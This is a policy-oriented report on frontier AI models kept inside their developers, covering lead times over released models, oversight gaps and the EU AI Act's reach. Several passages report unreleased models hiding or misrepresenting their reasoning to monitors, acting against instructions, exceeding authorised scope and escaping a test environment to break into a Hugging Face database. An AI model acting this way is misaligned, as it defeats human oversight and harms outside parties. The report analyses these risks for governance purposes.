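# Oversight of AI models that never leave their developer

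## Why a developer keeps its best model inside, and why oversight begins at release

Internal deployment means using an AI model only inside the organisation that built it. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic use their newest models for their own coding, experiments and training runs, often well before customers can try them. Most AI rules, and most ways for outsiders to learn what AI can do, take effect only when a company offers a model to other people. The most capable model in the world at a given time may therefore be one that regulators, independent testers and the public have never examined.

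### What counts as internal

Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, distinguish internal deployment from external deployment, where customers or the public get access, and from development, where a tool exists but does no real work yet. A model can move from development into internal deployment without anybody announcing it, as engineers try it on a few tasks, then on more, until the company relies on it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a policy post of November 2026, uses a similar division and sets out different safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment.

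An "unreleased model" here means one that nobody outside the developer can use as a product, for now or for good. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) has a broader scope. It counts every model that does "privileged tasks" inside a lab, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure, even if the public can use the same model. The broader scope has merit, since a model on general sale can still do damage inside the company with permissions that no customer gets. But anyone can at least test a model that is on sale, so the narrower definition better fits the question of what outsiders can know.

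A developer with a strong new model in use among its staff has roughly four options:

- Use it internally for a while, then release it. The months between a capability existing inside the company and a model with that capability going on sale are the lead time. Anthropic has said that its staff used its Mythos model widely during the later stages of its development.
- Give it to a small set of chosen outside users and refuse everyone else, which is a restricted release.
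- Keep it internal for good.
- Keep it internal as a "teacher", and sell smaller "student" models that learned from its answers.

These reasons overlap in practice. A developer can use a model to train student models in the months before releasing it. While the model is still internal, outsiders can't tell whether its release is delayed or the developer has decided never to release it, and the developer may not have decided yet.

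Selling students depends on distillation, which *Towards a theory of model distillation* (Boix-Adserà, 2024) describes as replacing a complicated model with a simpler one that approximates it. Developers usually distill a language model by recording the teacher's responses to a large number of questions and tasks, then training the student on them, adjusting its parameters until its outputs come close to the teacher's. The student can be much smaller, so it costs less to run. Boix-Adserà proves that distillation can take far fewer resources than learning from scratch, but says that how far models can be distilled is still largely an open question. A student may match its teacher on some tasks and fall well short on others.

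Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Several laws use it as a threshold because a developer can count it before anyone knows what the model can do. The capability frontier is the most that any existing model can do. The public frontier counts only released models, while the private frontier counts all of them. If a developer sells only student models, the public frontier can keep rising while the model they learned from stays hidden from the public.

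### Reasons to hold a model back

The oldest reason to keep a model inside is cost. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) developed their version of distillation, described in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, because averaging the predictions of many models gave better results but running all of them for a large number of users could cost too much. They compressed the group into a single model and used the method to improve the acoustic model of a heavily used commercial system. Very large language models present the same problem. The developer pays for training once and for computation at every query, so a model that would lose money with the general public may still be worth running for a few thousand engineers whose time is expensive.

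Another reason to keep a model inside is the risk of misuse. A model that is good at finding software flaws can help attackers as well as defenders, and a company knows its own employees better than it can know anonymous customers.

A developer may also keep a model inside because it cannot make the model safe enough to release. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They told her that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than anything on sale, that these models have been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that the companies have struggled to make them safe enough for the public. Some of the most advanced models reportedly hide their reasoning or give the humans who monitor them a misleading version of it. As a result,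 people at both companies are debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and some want to stop training new ones.

The sources are anonymous, and people worried enough to talk to a reporter are probably not a random sample of employees. The companies' replies support part of the account. An OpenAI spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow releases, and an Anthropic spokesperson mentioned delays to the pre-training of a recent model to allow for more security. Neither reply is evidence of how much stronger the unreleased models are.

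A developer may also resume using a model after trouble in testing. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had pulled back an unreleased model that had, among other things, publicly posted benchmark results against instructions. According to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, an OpenAI researcher later said the company had improved its safeguards and redeployed the model internally.

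Developers also want to keep information from competitors. Charnock and colleagues point out that a rival could learn about a new training run well before release from details of a model's family or of how a company divides its computing power. Release also lets competitors collect the model's answers and use them to train their own models, a technique called distillation.

The last reason, which may grow the fastest, is that the model helps to build its successor. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2025 that AI wrote about 90% of the company's internal code. In June 2026 Anthropic put the figure at "over 80%", which suggests the two counts measured different things. Both figures are the company's own. Charnock and colleagues also cite Anthropic's report of a fourfold average gain in productivity among staff who used Mythos Preview. OpenAI said the share of its computing power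 devoted to writing internal AI code had grown a hundredfold over six months. If numbers like these are even half right, a developer slows its own research whenever it moves chips from its researchers to its customers, and a company that gets a strong internal model first can use it to build the next one sooner.

Revenue, however, gives developers a reason to release their best models. Some of the employees who spoke to Mills fear that executives will choose profits over safety, which would mean releasing too much. BusinessToday's *'Stop training new models'* describes a compromise already under discussion, in which companies could offer enterprise, scientific and mathematical applications but keep the full model to themselves. That would bring in money without a general release, making it easier to afford to keep the model internal for a long time.

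### How internal use differs from a product

Kwon and Casper describe an internal model that has no customers and is also configured differently from the later product, mostly in ways that make it harder to oversee.

A company that sells a chatbot trains it to refuse harmful requests and adds other safeguards, such as content filters and limits on use. Its own researchers often work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, because refusals interfere with their work. A malicious employee, or a thief who got into the company's systems, could use those versions too.

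Even when a lab removes the refusals and filters that guard against a model's user, it can add monitoring that guards against the model itself. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), OpenAI now monitors all internal uses that involve tools, meaning software through which a model can act, such as a web browser. However, Charnock and colleagues mention that David Rein of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

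Models have wider permissions inside the developer than they do after release. A customer's chatbot cannot run code on its maker's servers, but an internal research model may read the company's private code, write experimental code, launch training runs and call on other AI systems. An employee with the right access can also rewrite its standing instructions. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese summary of OpenAI's November post, reports that the company's frontier models have no access to the live internet during training. Once a model enters internal deployment, staff can connect it to the wider internet, Slack, code and internal infrastructure, and OpenAI acknowledges that the risk rises at this point.

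Internal models also lack fixed versions. Customers who build on a model want it to stay the same, so a seller has reason to keep named versions stable. Inside the company, engineers can evaluate a model and then train it on the company's own code, which makes it much better at navigating the company's systems. They can also connect it to other models or split it into variants that develop separately. Each change may look minor, but after enough of them, the old test results no longer describe the model in use.

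An internal model also has no outside users to notice its faults. When a model is sold as a product, customers complain, academics test it, journalists write about it and competitors look for weaknesses, whether or not the seller cooperates. Kwon and Casper argue that internal deployment generates no such signals and that outsiders learn only what the company chooses to release. This is slightly too strong, since employees talk and a model can leave traces on other people's computers. In July 2026, OpenAI models under internal test escaped their isolated environment and broke into a database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools. But a break-in is a poor substitute for ordinary feedback because it reveals a fault only after the damage is done.

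### Why duties begin at the sale

Kwon and Casper trace the emphasis on release to product-market regulation and its assumptions that development ends before deployment, that the risk comes from use outside the company, and that duties should begin at market entry.

Starting oversight at release works well for most goods. A faulty toaster can hurt the engineer testing it, which workplace law covers, but it cannot hurt the public until a shop sells it. A sale is also convenient for regulators because it has a date and an identifiable seller, and an inspector can buy the product and take it apart. Harm tends to grow with the number of units sold, so a check just before sales begin comes before nearly all of the harm. Transformer draws a comparison with General Motors letting employees drive souped-up trucks in a closed arena, where they may wreck the trucks and injure themselves but nobody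 outside is at risk.

Much of AI policy adopted this scheme. The EU's AI Act refers to "placing on the market" and "putting into service", and the laws of California and New York define deployment as making a model available to a third party, though both states' laws have separate provisions on internal use. Companies also voluntarily promised the Biden White House that they would publish reports for "all new significant model public releases", which did not cover models kept inside the company. Even for released models, companies did not always keep this promise strictly. Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI* recounts that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published its safety test results, and that OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities and tests.

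Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compares AI to a new aeroplane that crashes onto people on the ground during a test flight, which is a better comparison than the truck. Hugging Face was in the position of the people on the ground. An internal model can also cause harm more slowly, in a way that a toaster cannot. If it writes research code and generates training data, it can pass its faults on to later models, including those that the company eventually sells. For this reason, Kwon and Casper describe internal deployment as "upstream" of external deployment.

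In some industries the danger starts before there is anything to sell, and regulators already oversee that period. The American nuclear regulator keeps inspectors at nuclear facilities, and drug companies must submit trial protocols to the Food and Drug Administration before and during testing.

A check at release is still useful because a public launch gives a model's abilities to vast numbers of anonymous people, which is the widest exposure. Kwon and Casper accept that rules which reach too far into the lab could burden legitimate research, and that developers have real trade secrets to protect. These are reasons to keep a check at release, but they do little to justify having no check before it, particularly if a developer may decide never to release the model. Kwon and Casper also worry that if oversight concentrates on released models, developers may keep their most capable systems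 inside, where oversight is weakest. That is a prediction, and so far companies and their employees have given safety and commercial reasons for holding models back.

### Five channels to the outside

People outside the developer can still learn about an unreleased model in five ways. One is EU law, which could require a developer to document the model and report on it, although *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) calls it "an open question" whether the Act covers internal deployment. Another is American law. California requires the largest developers to send the state confidential summaries of the risks from internal use.

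External evaluators, who test models or review a developer's safety claims, sometimes get access to a model before its release or when there is no release. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four of them. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the agreements but objected that they fell short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had pledged. Apollo Research, one of the four, will work with selected unreleased models and publish two reports, from which OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information.

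Incident reports and insiders are a fourth channel, and Mills's article is an example. The remaining channel is indirect. Anyone can compare the models on sale using public benchmarks, which are standard tests, and forecasters extend the trend in the scores to estimate what comes next. An unreleased model is included only if its developer publishes a result.

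## How far unreleased models have run ahead of released ones

Companies announce when they release a model but seldom say when they first had a model with its abilities. For most of the models below, the lead time therefore starts on the day outsiders heard about the model, so the real lead was longer by an unknown amount.

The most reliable evidence available is companies' own documents, although the companies decide what goes into them. Statements from named people are less reliable, and anonymous reports are less reliable still. A few of the dates are inferred.

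### From GPT-4 to Behemoth

OpenAI has said it spent six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it in March 2023, so its staff had a working GPT-4 for at least that long.

A year later the gap looked smaller. In June 2024 Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told Fortune that the company had capable models in its labs but that "they're not that far ahead of what the public has access to for free". *OpenAI CTO dampens expectations of radically improved AI models*, an article in The Decoder, reports that Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, took this as confirmation that progress had reached a plateau. It also mentions another explanation, which is that OpenAI had only just begun training its next frontier models. A lab's lead varies with its training schedule and tends to be widest just before a release and narrowest just after one, when the lab has released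 its best model and hasn't finished the next. Murati's remark may well have been right about June 2024, but it is weak evidence of the gap at other times.

Companies sometimes keep a model internal because it isn't good enough to release. Llama 4 Behemoth may be an example. Meta announced it in April 2025, while still training it, as the teacher for the smaller Llama 4 models, but seems never to have released it. Press reports that year blamed disappointing performance, and if they were right, Behemoth may have had no lead over released models.

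### Mythos, and the part the public never got

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, and gave access to a little over 40 organisations, as Axios reported in *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5 to everyone. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, the successor to the Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The general release came nine weeks after the restricted one, not counting the time Anthropic's staff had the Preview before April.

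Nine weeks is a fair estimate of the lead for most tasks, but not for the ones that made Anthropic hold the Preview back. Fable 5 automatically passes certain requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model. The public therefore got the general abilities of the Mythos class in June without the most dangerous ones.

Anthropic kept this arrangement in November. The Indian Express' *Anthropic unveils Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 ahead of potential IPO* describes two versions of the same model, with Fable 5.2 on general sale and Mythos 5.2 restricted to vetted organisations. Anthropic reports that the public version scored 74.6% on a test of scientific research tasks and the restricted one 75.3%, a difference of only 0.7 percentage points. But Anthropic had by then restricted access to the cybersecurity abilities for seven months.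 Selected outsiders could use those abilities, so they were never secret in the way that a purely internal model is.

The nine weeks measure the time to the first release in June, and the public got steady access only later. Within days of that release, Amazon told American officials about a way around Fable's safeguards, and the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down both Fable and Mythos. New export controls then led the company to take them offline entirely, according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026). By the start of September, Anthropic was releasing updated versions of both.

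### Model 2

The best-documented unreleased model is Anthropic's "Model 2". In an August 2026 risk report covering events up to 15 July, Anthropic disclosed that its staff were making heavy use of the model, which was more capable than Mythos 5, and wrote that "We do not currently have plans to release this model externally". The company told Axios, for *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), that it routinely trains exploratory versions it doesn't intend to release and that Model 2 was one of them. Xataka's *Anthropic ha construido un modelo mejor que Mythos* presents the model as too powerful for the public, which goes well beyond what the company said.

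Model 2 is also the only unreleased model for which outsiders have figures on the size of the lead. *Anthropic自曝“私藏核武器”，Model 2比Mythos 5更强* (2026), by 新智元, cites an online commentator's figures for the AECI, a composite capability score: 158.91 for Mythos Preview, 161.29 for Mythos 5 and 162.79 for Model 2. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, gives the same 1.5-point gap between Mythos 5 and Model 2 and equates it to about a month of progress. That is roughly consistent with Anthropic's earlier pace. Its score rose 2.38 points between Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, which came out nine weeks apart, and at that rate 1.5 points would take a little under six weeks.

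A second measure suggests a larger lead. On a test built from Anthropic's own research work, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, while the company's human researchers score 85%. thezvi suspects that the composite score is too low because Anthropic didn't bother giving an internal model a full set of general skills, and he guesses that Model 2 was several releases ahead for internal purposes. That may put too much weight on one test, since Mythos Preview scored 54.8% on it, higher than Mythos 5, even though Mythos 5 is stronger on the composite score. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic called Model 2 a "noticeable improvement" for many internal tasks but a smaller step than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview.

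Anthropic tested this model less thoroughly than its products, skipping part of its usual set of tests because it planned no release. It also acknowledged that its most concrete task-based tests no longer detect improvements. The model's lead over released models could therefore be larger than measured, and even Anthropic might not know.

It is also unclear whether the model will be released. 新智元 points out that Anthropic also said in April that it didn't plan to release Mythos publicly, and Fable 5 came out two months later. Fable 5.2 may since have caught up with Model 2, but confirming that would take a direct comparison.

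### OpenAI's Astra models

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a short lead, as far as the dates show. Axios had reported its delay by 10 August 2026, in *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). OpenAI had slowed the release because it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level of cybersecurity risk in its own safety framework. It released the model on 3 September (Axios, *AI models are becoming unknowable*, 2026), so the lead was at least three and a half weeks. In July OpenAI had been testing an unreleased model more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, then its strongest named model. If that was an early Astra, the lead was about seven weeks.

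On 8 September 2026, five days after releasing Astra, OpenAI revealed that it already had a more powerful unreleased model, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). This is the clearest contrast with Murati's account, since in 2024 OpenAI was still near the start of training its next model.

GPT-6.1 Astra's lead over released models is harder to estimate. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved a public release planned for October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. When Anthropic published its scores for Fable 5.2 on 9 November, it still used GPT-6 Astra as the OpenAI model for comparison, which suggests that 6.1 had not yet been released. If so, the lead was at least six weeks. The version number suggests a modest improvement over GPT-6 Astra, but this is weak evidence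 because version numbers are marketing decisions.

### The mathematics results

The most impressive results from unreleased models are proofs. OpenAI credited the model it disclosed on 8 September with a proof concerning the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow and are the subject of one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that the proof was for a "forced" version of the problem, in which an outside force acts on the fluid. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from the same model. Many came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. In late November the press was still calling the model unreleased, which put its lead at eleven weeks so far.

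In a more recent case, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced on 20 November that he and Claude had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean code. He considered the written version, a machine-generated draft of more than 250,000 pages, too unreadable to post. The timeline in his note runs from 6 October to 16 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026).

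The checking went quickly at first. Eisenstadt and Metz report in *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis* that Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran the code on his own computer and told Bloomberg he had seen at least three other verifications by professional mathematicians. James Maynard of Oxford said he was "98 or 99 percent certain", according to The New York Times, as cited in Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem*.

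Lean can confirm only that the argument establishes the theorem written at the top of the file. People have to confirm that this theorem is the Riemann hypothesis and that nobody added an extra assumption. They also have to understand the argument, and in WGCU's *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026), Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers said that he did not understand it yet. The proof is probably correct, but it is a long way from official acceptance. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prize, still listed the problem as unsolved on the day of the announcement, and its rules require at least two years to pass after publication before it considers an award.

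It is less certain that the proof came from an unreleased model than that it is correct. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* notes that Alpöge's announcement did not specify a version of Claude. Axios described it as an unreleased "research" version, which is plausible because Anthropic had said in August that an unreleased Claude had improved a known result about the same problem. But if Alpöge changed versions during the work, the final model might have been only days old.

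These proofs are weaker evidence of a general lead than their fame suggests. Mathematics suits language models unusually well because Lean can check the work automatically, so a system can try a huge number of arguments and keep the ones that pass. Very few other kinds of work can be checked so strictly. Expert guidance matters as well. Alpöge had been planning for this problem since his student days, and he steered Claude towards the approach that worked.

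Differences in computing power also make the gap harder to measure. Anthropic says that it used 1,000 agents running Fable 5.2, a model anyone can buy, to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Few customers could afford to try that. Some results that seem to show a better unreleased model may come from an ordinary model with a far bigger computing budget, and the published accounts of the Riemann proof don't distinguish between these explanations. OpenAI claimed that its mathematics model was more powerful than Astra and did not limit the claim to mathematics, but the public evidence for it is mathematical.

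### "Far more capable"

The claim of a large general lead rests mainly on the anonymous sources in Mills's article, who described the unreleased models as far more capable than anything on sale. Axios published the article on 24 November, two weeks after the release of Fable 5.2, so if the description is accurate, unreleased models were still far ahead after that release.

Neither company denied having such models. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already said on the record in August that the company's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). His statement supports the existence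 of several models and the worry about controlling them, but doesn't indicate how capable they are.

The claim that unreleased models are "far more capable" is hard to reconcile with the August figures for Model 2, which put Anthropic's best internal model a month or two ahead. Both may be true if the companies trained something much stronger in the autumn. Or employees losing sleep over a model's hacking or mathematics may be judging the whole model by those abilities. The concrete examples in the coverage are the proofs and the July break-in at Hugging Face. They fit the second explanation slightly better but don't rule out the first.

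Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous* (2026) reports that critics of the labs say frightening disclosures help protect the industry from competitors. The article appeared days after Anthropic's record stock market debut. But the charge is hard to apply to these sources, because some of them want their employers to stop training new models altogether, which is unlikely to protect the business.

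The debate inside the companies could also change unreleased models' lead over released ones. Keeping models internal would lengthen it, while stopping training would let released models catch up. Ta Nea's *OpenAI και Anthropic έφτιαξαν μοντέλα AI που τρέμουν να βγάλουν στην αγορά* (2026) stresses that none of these options is an official decision. The most worried researchers regard even in-house use as profoundly risky, so they aren't asking for a longer lead.

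Better evidence may be coming. On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published an essay with figures on the company's progress in pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. If companies keep publishing such figures, they would be a better guide to the size of the lead than descriptions from anonymous sources.

### Whether the leads are growing

The table gives the minimum lead in each case that has usable dates. A plus sign means the true lead is at least that long.

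| Model | First date for the count | General release | Lead | What the lead covers | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | autumn 2022 | March 2023 | about 6 months | general ability | company statement |
| Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | 9 June 2026, as Fable 5 | 9+ weeks | general ability; 7+ months for restricted cybersecurity work | company announcements |
| Model 2 | 15 July 2026 | none planned | end date unknown | general ability, by a small margin | company document |
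| GPT-6 Astra | 10 August 2026 | 3 September 2026 | 3+ weeks | general ability | company statement |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | 8 September 2026 | none by 24 November | 11+ weeks | mathematics | company statement |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | 28 September 2026 | apparently none by 9 November | 6+ weeks | unclear | press report and inference |
| Claude used for the Riemann proof | 16 November 2026 | none by 24 November | 1+ week | mathematics | named claim for the proof, press report for "unreleased" |

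Competition is the main reason to expect unreleased models to be only a short time ahead of released ones. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Logan Graham, who works on AI risks at the company, guessed that other companies would release similar models in six to eighteen months. Less than five months later, OpenAI said Astra had reached OpenAI's critical cybersecurity threshold, as Axios reported in *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The two companies' measures aren't directly comparable, and OpenAI limited the strongest cyber features to trusted testers. Still, if a company withheld a model for a year, a rival would probably be selling something similar by then.

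Revenue also gives labs a reason to release their models. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* reports that both labs issued warnings, launched their most powerful models yet and filed to go public within the same two weeks. Anthropic called for a slower pace in September and released Fable 5.2 in November, shortly before its stock market debut.

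Other pressures delay releases. Safety work delayed GPT-4, and safety concerns later delayed Astra and led OpenAI to shelve its successor. Governments have begun to cause delays too. In June the Trump administration asked OpenAI to limit its next release, and Altman told staff that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The same administration insists that America can't pause because China won't, so its influence on lead times is hard to predict.

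Serving cost looks like a more temporary obstacle. A leaked draft quoted in WaveSpeed's *What Is Claude Mythos?* described Mythos as "very expensive to serve" and included a promise to make it more efficient before any general release. By November, Anthropic was charging about 20% less for Fable 5.2 than for the previous version. If the engineering goes well, high serving costs delay a release by months at most.

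Anthropic already has a reason to keep Model 2 internal, since its staff rely on it to write code and generate training data. A company gives up little revenue by holding such a model back if customers aren't rushing to buy, and thezvi thinks the relatively low adoption of Fable 5 suggests they aren't. He adds that a company might keep a model internal to avoid speeding up everyone else.

The record doesn't show leads getting longer, measured in months. Every completed lead from 2026 has a known minimum shorter than GPT-4's six months. But the completed leads are a biased sample, because a model kept internal for a year can't be counted among them until the year is over, and companies may have others they haven't disclosed. A general lead of one to three months is well supported for 2026. Longer leads are documented only for restricted cybersecurity work, and the lead in mathematics is nearly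 three months so far.

Months may be the wrong unit for measuring this lead. If AI is speeding up its own development, as Axios and the companies both claim, a lab gets further ahead in the same amount of time. If progress were now twice as fast as in 2023, a three-month lead would represent as much improvement as GPT-4's six-month lead did. The capability gap could therefore be widening even while the time gap stays flat or shrinks.

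## When the EU AI Act covers a model used only internally

The EU's AI Act has no article on internal deployment. Whether it covers an unreleased model depends on a few definitions, drawn largely from product law, that lawyers can read in more than one way. No court has ruled on the question. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office and has published its interpretation in *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines do not bind companies, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

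### Systems, models and "own use"

The Act distinguishes AI models from AI systems. A model is the trained network, while a system combines a model with whatever it needs to do a job, such as an interface, tools and access to files. A coding agent is a system in which the model writes the code and the software around it opens files, runs programs and submits changes.

Article 2(1)(a), which sets the Act's scope, applies to providers that place AI systems on the EU market or put them into service. For general-purpose models it mentions only placing on the market. The terms have these definitions:

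- Placing on the market (Article 3(9)) is the first making available of a system or a general-purpose model on the EU market.
- Making available (Article 3(10)) is supply for distribution or use on that market "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anybody pays.
- Putting into service (Article 3(11)) exists only for systems. It means supplying a system for first use, either directly to a deployer or "for own use in the Union", for its intended purpose.

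A company that builds a system and gives it to its own staff in the EU appears to have supplied it for its own use there. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, notes that the Act's definition of an AI system does not distinguish between customers and employees. He adds that the provider decides a system's intended purpose, so internal work counts if that is what the developer meant the system for. It makes no difference whether the developer is European or American.

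Applying the Act to an internal AI system achieves little by itself. Most of the Act's duties for systems apply to uses it classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, and an agent that writes code for its own developer will usually not be one of them. The duties that would give a regulator the most information about a frontier model, such as evaluating it and assessing large-scale risks, fall on providers of general-purpose models and depend on the model being placed on the market. A developer could therefore accept that the Act covers its internal agent and still argue that the Act does not cover the model the agent runs on.

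### Staff and outputs in the EU

The Act can also cover a system because of who uses it. Article 2(1)(b) covers deployers established or located in the EU, and a deployer is any person or body using a system under its own authority. Pistillo gives the example of an American developer whose technical staff in Europe use a coding agent built overseas. The employer seems the more natural deployer, since the staff work under its authority, but the Act covers the agent whether the deployer is the employer or the staff.

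Article 2(1)(c) covers providers and deployers outside the EU if someone uses their AI system's output in the EU. Output includes predictions, content, recommendations and decisions. Pistillo thinks the provision could cover a company that runs a research agent only in the United States but sends the results to colleagues in the EU who act on them.

Read literally, the output rule is very broad. It could cover an American developer's agent because code the agent wrote ended up in software used in Paris or Warsaw, and a court might hesitate to apply the Act for that reason alone. Both provisions also concern systems. Neither makes a general-purpose model count as placed on the market, so the developer's argument about the model is unaffected.

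### The argument from Recital 97

Pistillo answers that argument with Recital 97. A recital is an explanatory paragraph at the front of an EU law, which courts use to interpret the articles. Under Recital 97, a model counts as placed on the market when its provider "integrates an own model into its own AI system" and makes that system available or puts it into service.

He applies this to internal use. Frontier developers mostly use general-purpose models internally. A model is of little use to an engineer until it is connected to computing power, code and tools, which makes it part of a system. Google DeepMind's coding agent AlphaEvolve, for example, combines Gemini models with other software, and Google has used it to improve its data centres, its chip design and the training of Gemini models. A developer that gives such a system to its staff in the EU puts the system into service. Under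 Recital 97, the model inside then counts as placed on the market, so the duties for general-purpose models apply.

Pistillo adds that the opposite reading would be odd because the Act would then cover internal systems built on weaker, narrower models but leave out the most capable ones. This argument is the weaker half of his case, and he concedes in a footnote that this result may fit a law that imposes lighter duties on general-purpose models than on systems.

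The wording of Article 2(1)(a) is a serious obstacle. It mentions "putting into service" for systems but not for models in the same sentence, and the omission looks deliberate. If it was, Recital 97 would be adding a trigger that the article leaves out, and a recital cannot override an article. Pistillo relies on that principle elsewhere, when he rejects a broad research exemption that Recital 109 seems to support. He could reasonably reply that Recital 97 only explains what "placed on the market" means, which the article leaves open, but a developer with a lot at stake would probably still contest that reading.

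A developer could argue that its internal model falls outside the Act's definition of a general-purpose model. Article 3(63) leaves out models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they are placed on the market. Recital 97 describes a narrower exclusion, only for models whose "sole purpose" is research, development and prototyping, so a model that also writes ordinary product code would not qualify. The recital has a separate exception for some purely internal processes, which a developer would also try to use.

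Pistillo also considers a bolder reading, in which internal use counts as placing on the market. The Commission's general guide to product rules describes commercial activity as providing goods in a business-related context, and the EU's deforestation law includes a trader's use of goods in its own business. On this reading, a developer that gives its staff a model for work might be making it available commercially. He admits that this reading would remove most of the difference between placing on the market and putting into service, and he thinks lawyers may not pursue it for that reason.

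The European Commission's guidelines support coverage more strongly than the text of the Act does. They repeat the integration clause from Recital 97. They also list internal use as an example of placing on the market if the company uses the model for processes essential to a product or service it supplies to others, or for processes that affect the rights of people in the EU. The Commission repeats this in its published answers to common questions. Under the guidelines, a model that meets either condition would count as placed on the market even if Pistillo's argument about integration fails. However, the guidelines don't define "essential", and the Commission intends to assess each case individually.

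Other writers mostly agree with Pistillo. Kwon and Casper reach the same conclusion by the same steps, so they add little independent support. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns companies not to assume that an in-house model is out of scope. Pistillo works for Apollo Research, which has campaigned for more attention to internal deployment, and his memorandum had not been reviewed when it appeared. His reading seems the better one for a model that European staff use daily, mainly because the Commission has endorsed its central step, but it is still a prediction about what a court would decide.

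### The research exemptions

A developer can also argue that its internal model is research. The Act has two exemptions that might help.

Article 2(8) excludes from the Act research, testing and development on a system or model, including planning, pre-training and fine-tuning, before anyone places it on the market or puts it into service. Pistillo reads this exclusion as ending at any deployment, internal or external. Recital 25 supports his reading, because the Act applies once a developer puts the resulting system into service. A developer in the middle of a training run is therefore outside the Act unless other duties have already begun. It is hard to decide when testing ends, because a model can move gradually into everyday internal use.

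Article 2(6) excludes from the Act systems and models that someone "specifically developed" for scientific research and development and put into service for that "sole purpose". The words "specifically" and "sole" make this exclusion narrow. A general-purpose model that a company trained to do many kinds of work does not easily fit it, even if a research team is using the model. Recital 25 also keeps other systems within the Act when people use them for research, and treats "product-oriented" research separately.

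The Act does not define scientific or product-oriented research, so Pistillo borrows from REACH, the EU's law on chemicals. REACH regulates scientific research more lightly if it is done under controlled conditions and uses less than one tonne of a substance a year. It has a separate category for research related to developing a product or substance, which can include trials in a pilot plant or in full-scale production. Pistillo takes two tests from this, the scale of the research and its purpose.

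He gives examples of AI research that would pass both. One is building a "model organism", a model that researchers deliberately train to misbehave to study the fault. Another is interpretability research, which tries to work out how a model computes its answers. For example, OpenAI trained models with an architecture similar to the outdated GPT-2 and forced most of their weights to zero to make their computation easier to follow. A project to make better use of the company's chips, or to improve the training of its next product, would count as product-oriented. Frontier developers mainly want internal agents to speed up that kind of work, so most of those agents would fall outside the exemption.

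The chemicals analogy has limits, several of which Pistillo points out himself. Some pure science is done on a very large scale. For example, the paper from one of the Large Hadron Collider's teams announcing the Higgs boson lists about 3,000 authors. European science policy might want to encourage an AI system capable of research on that scale. Purpose is also hard to determine, because a new learning method may begin as basic research and end up in the company's next commercial model. Models also have no unit of quantity equivalent to the tonne.

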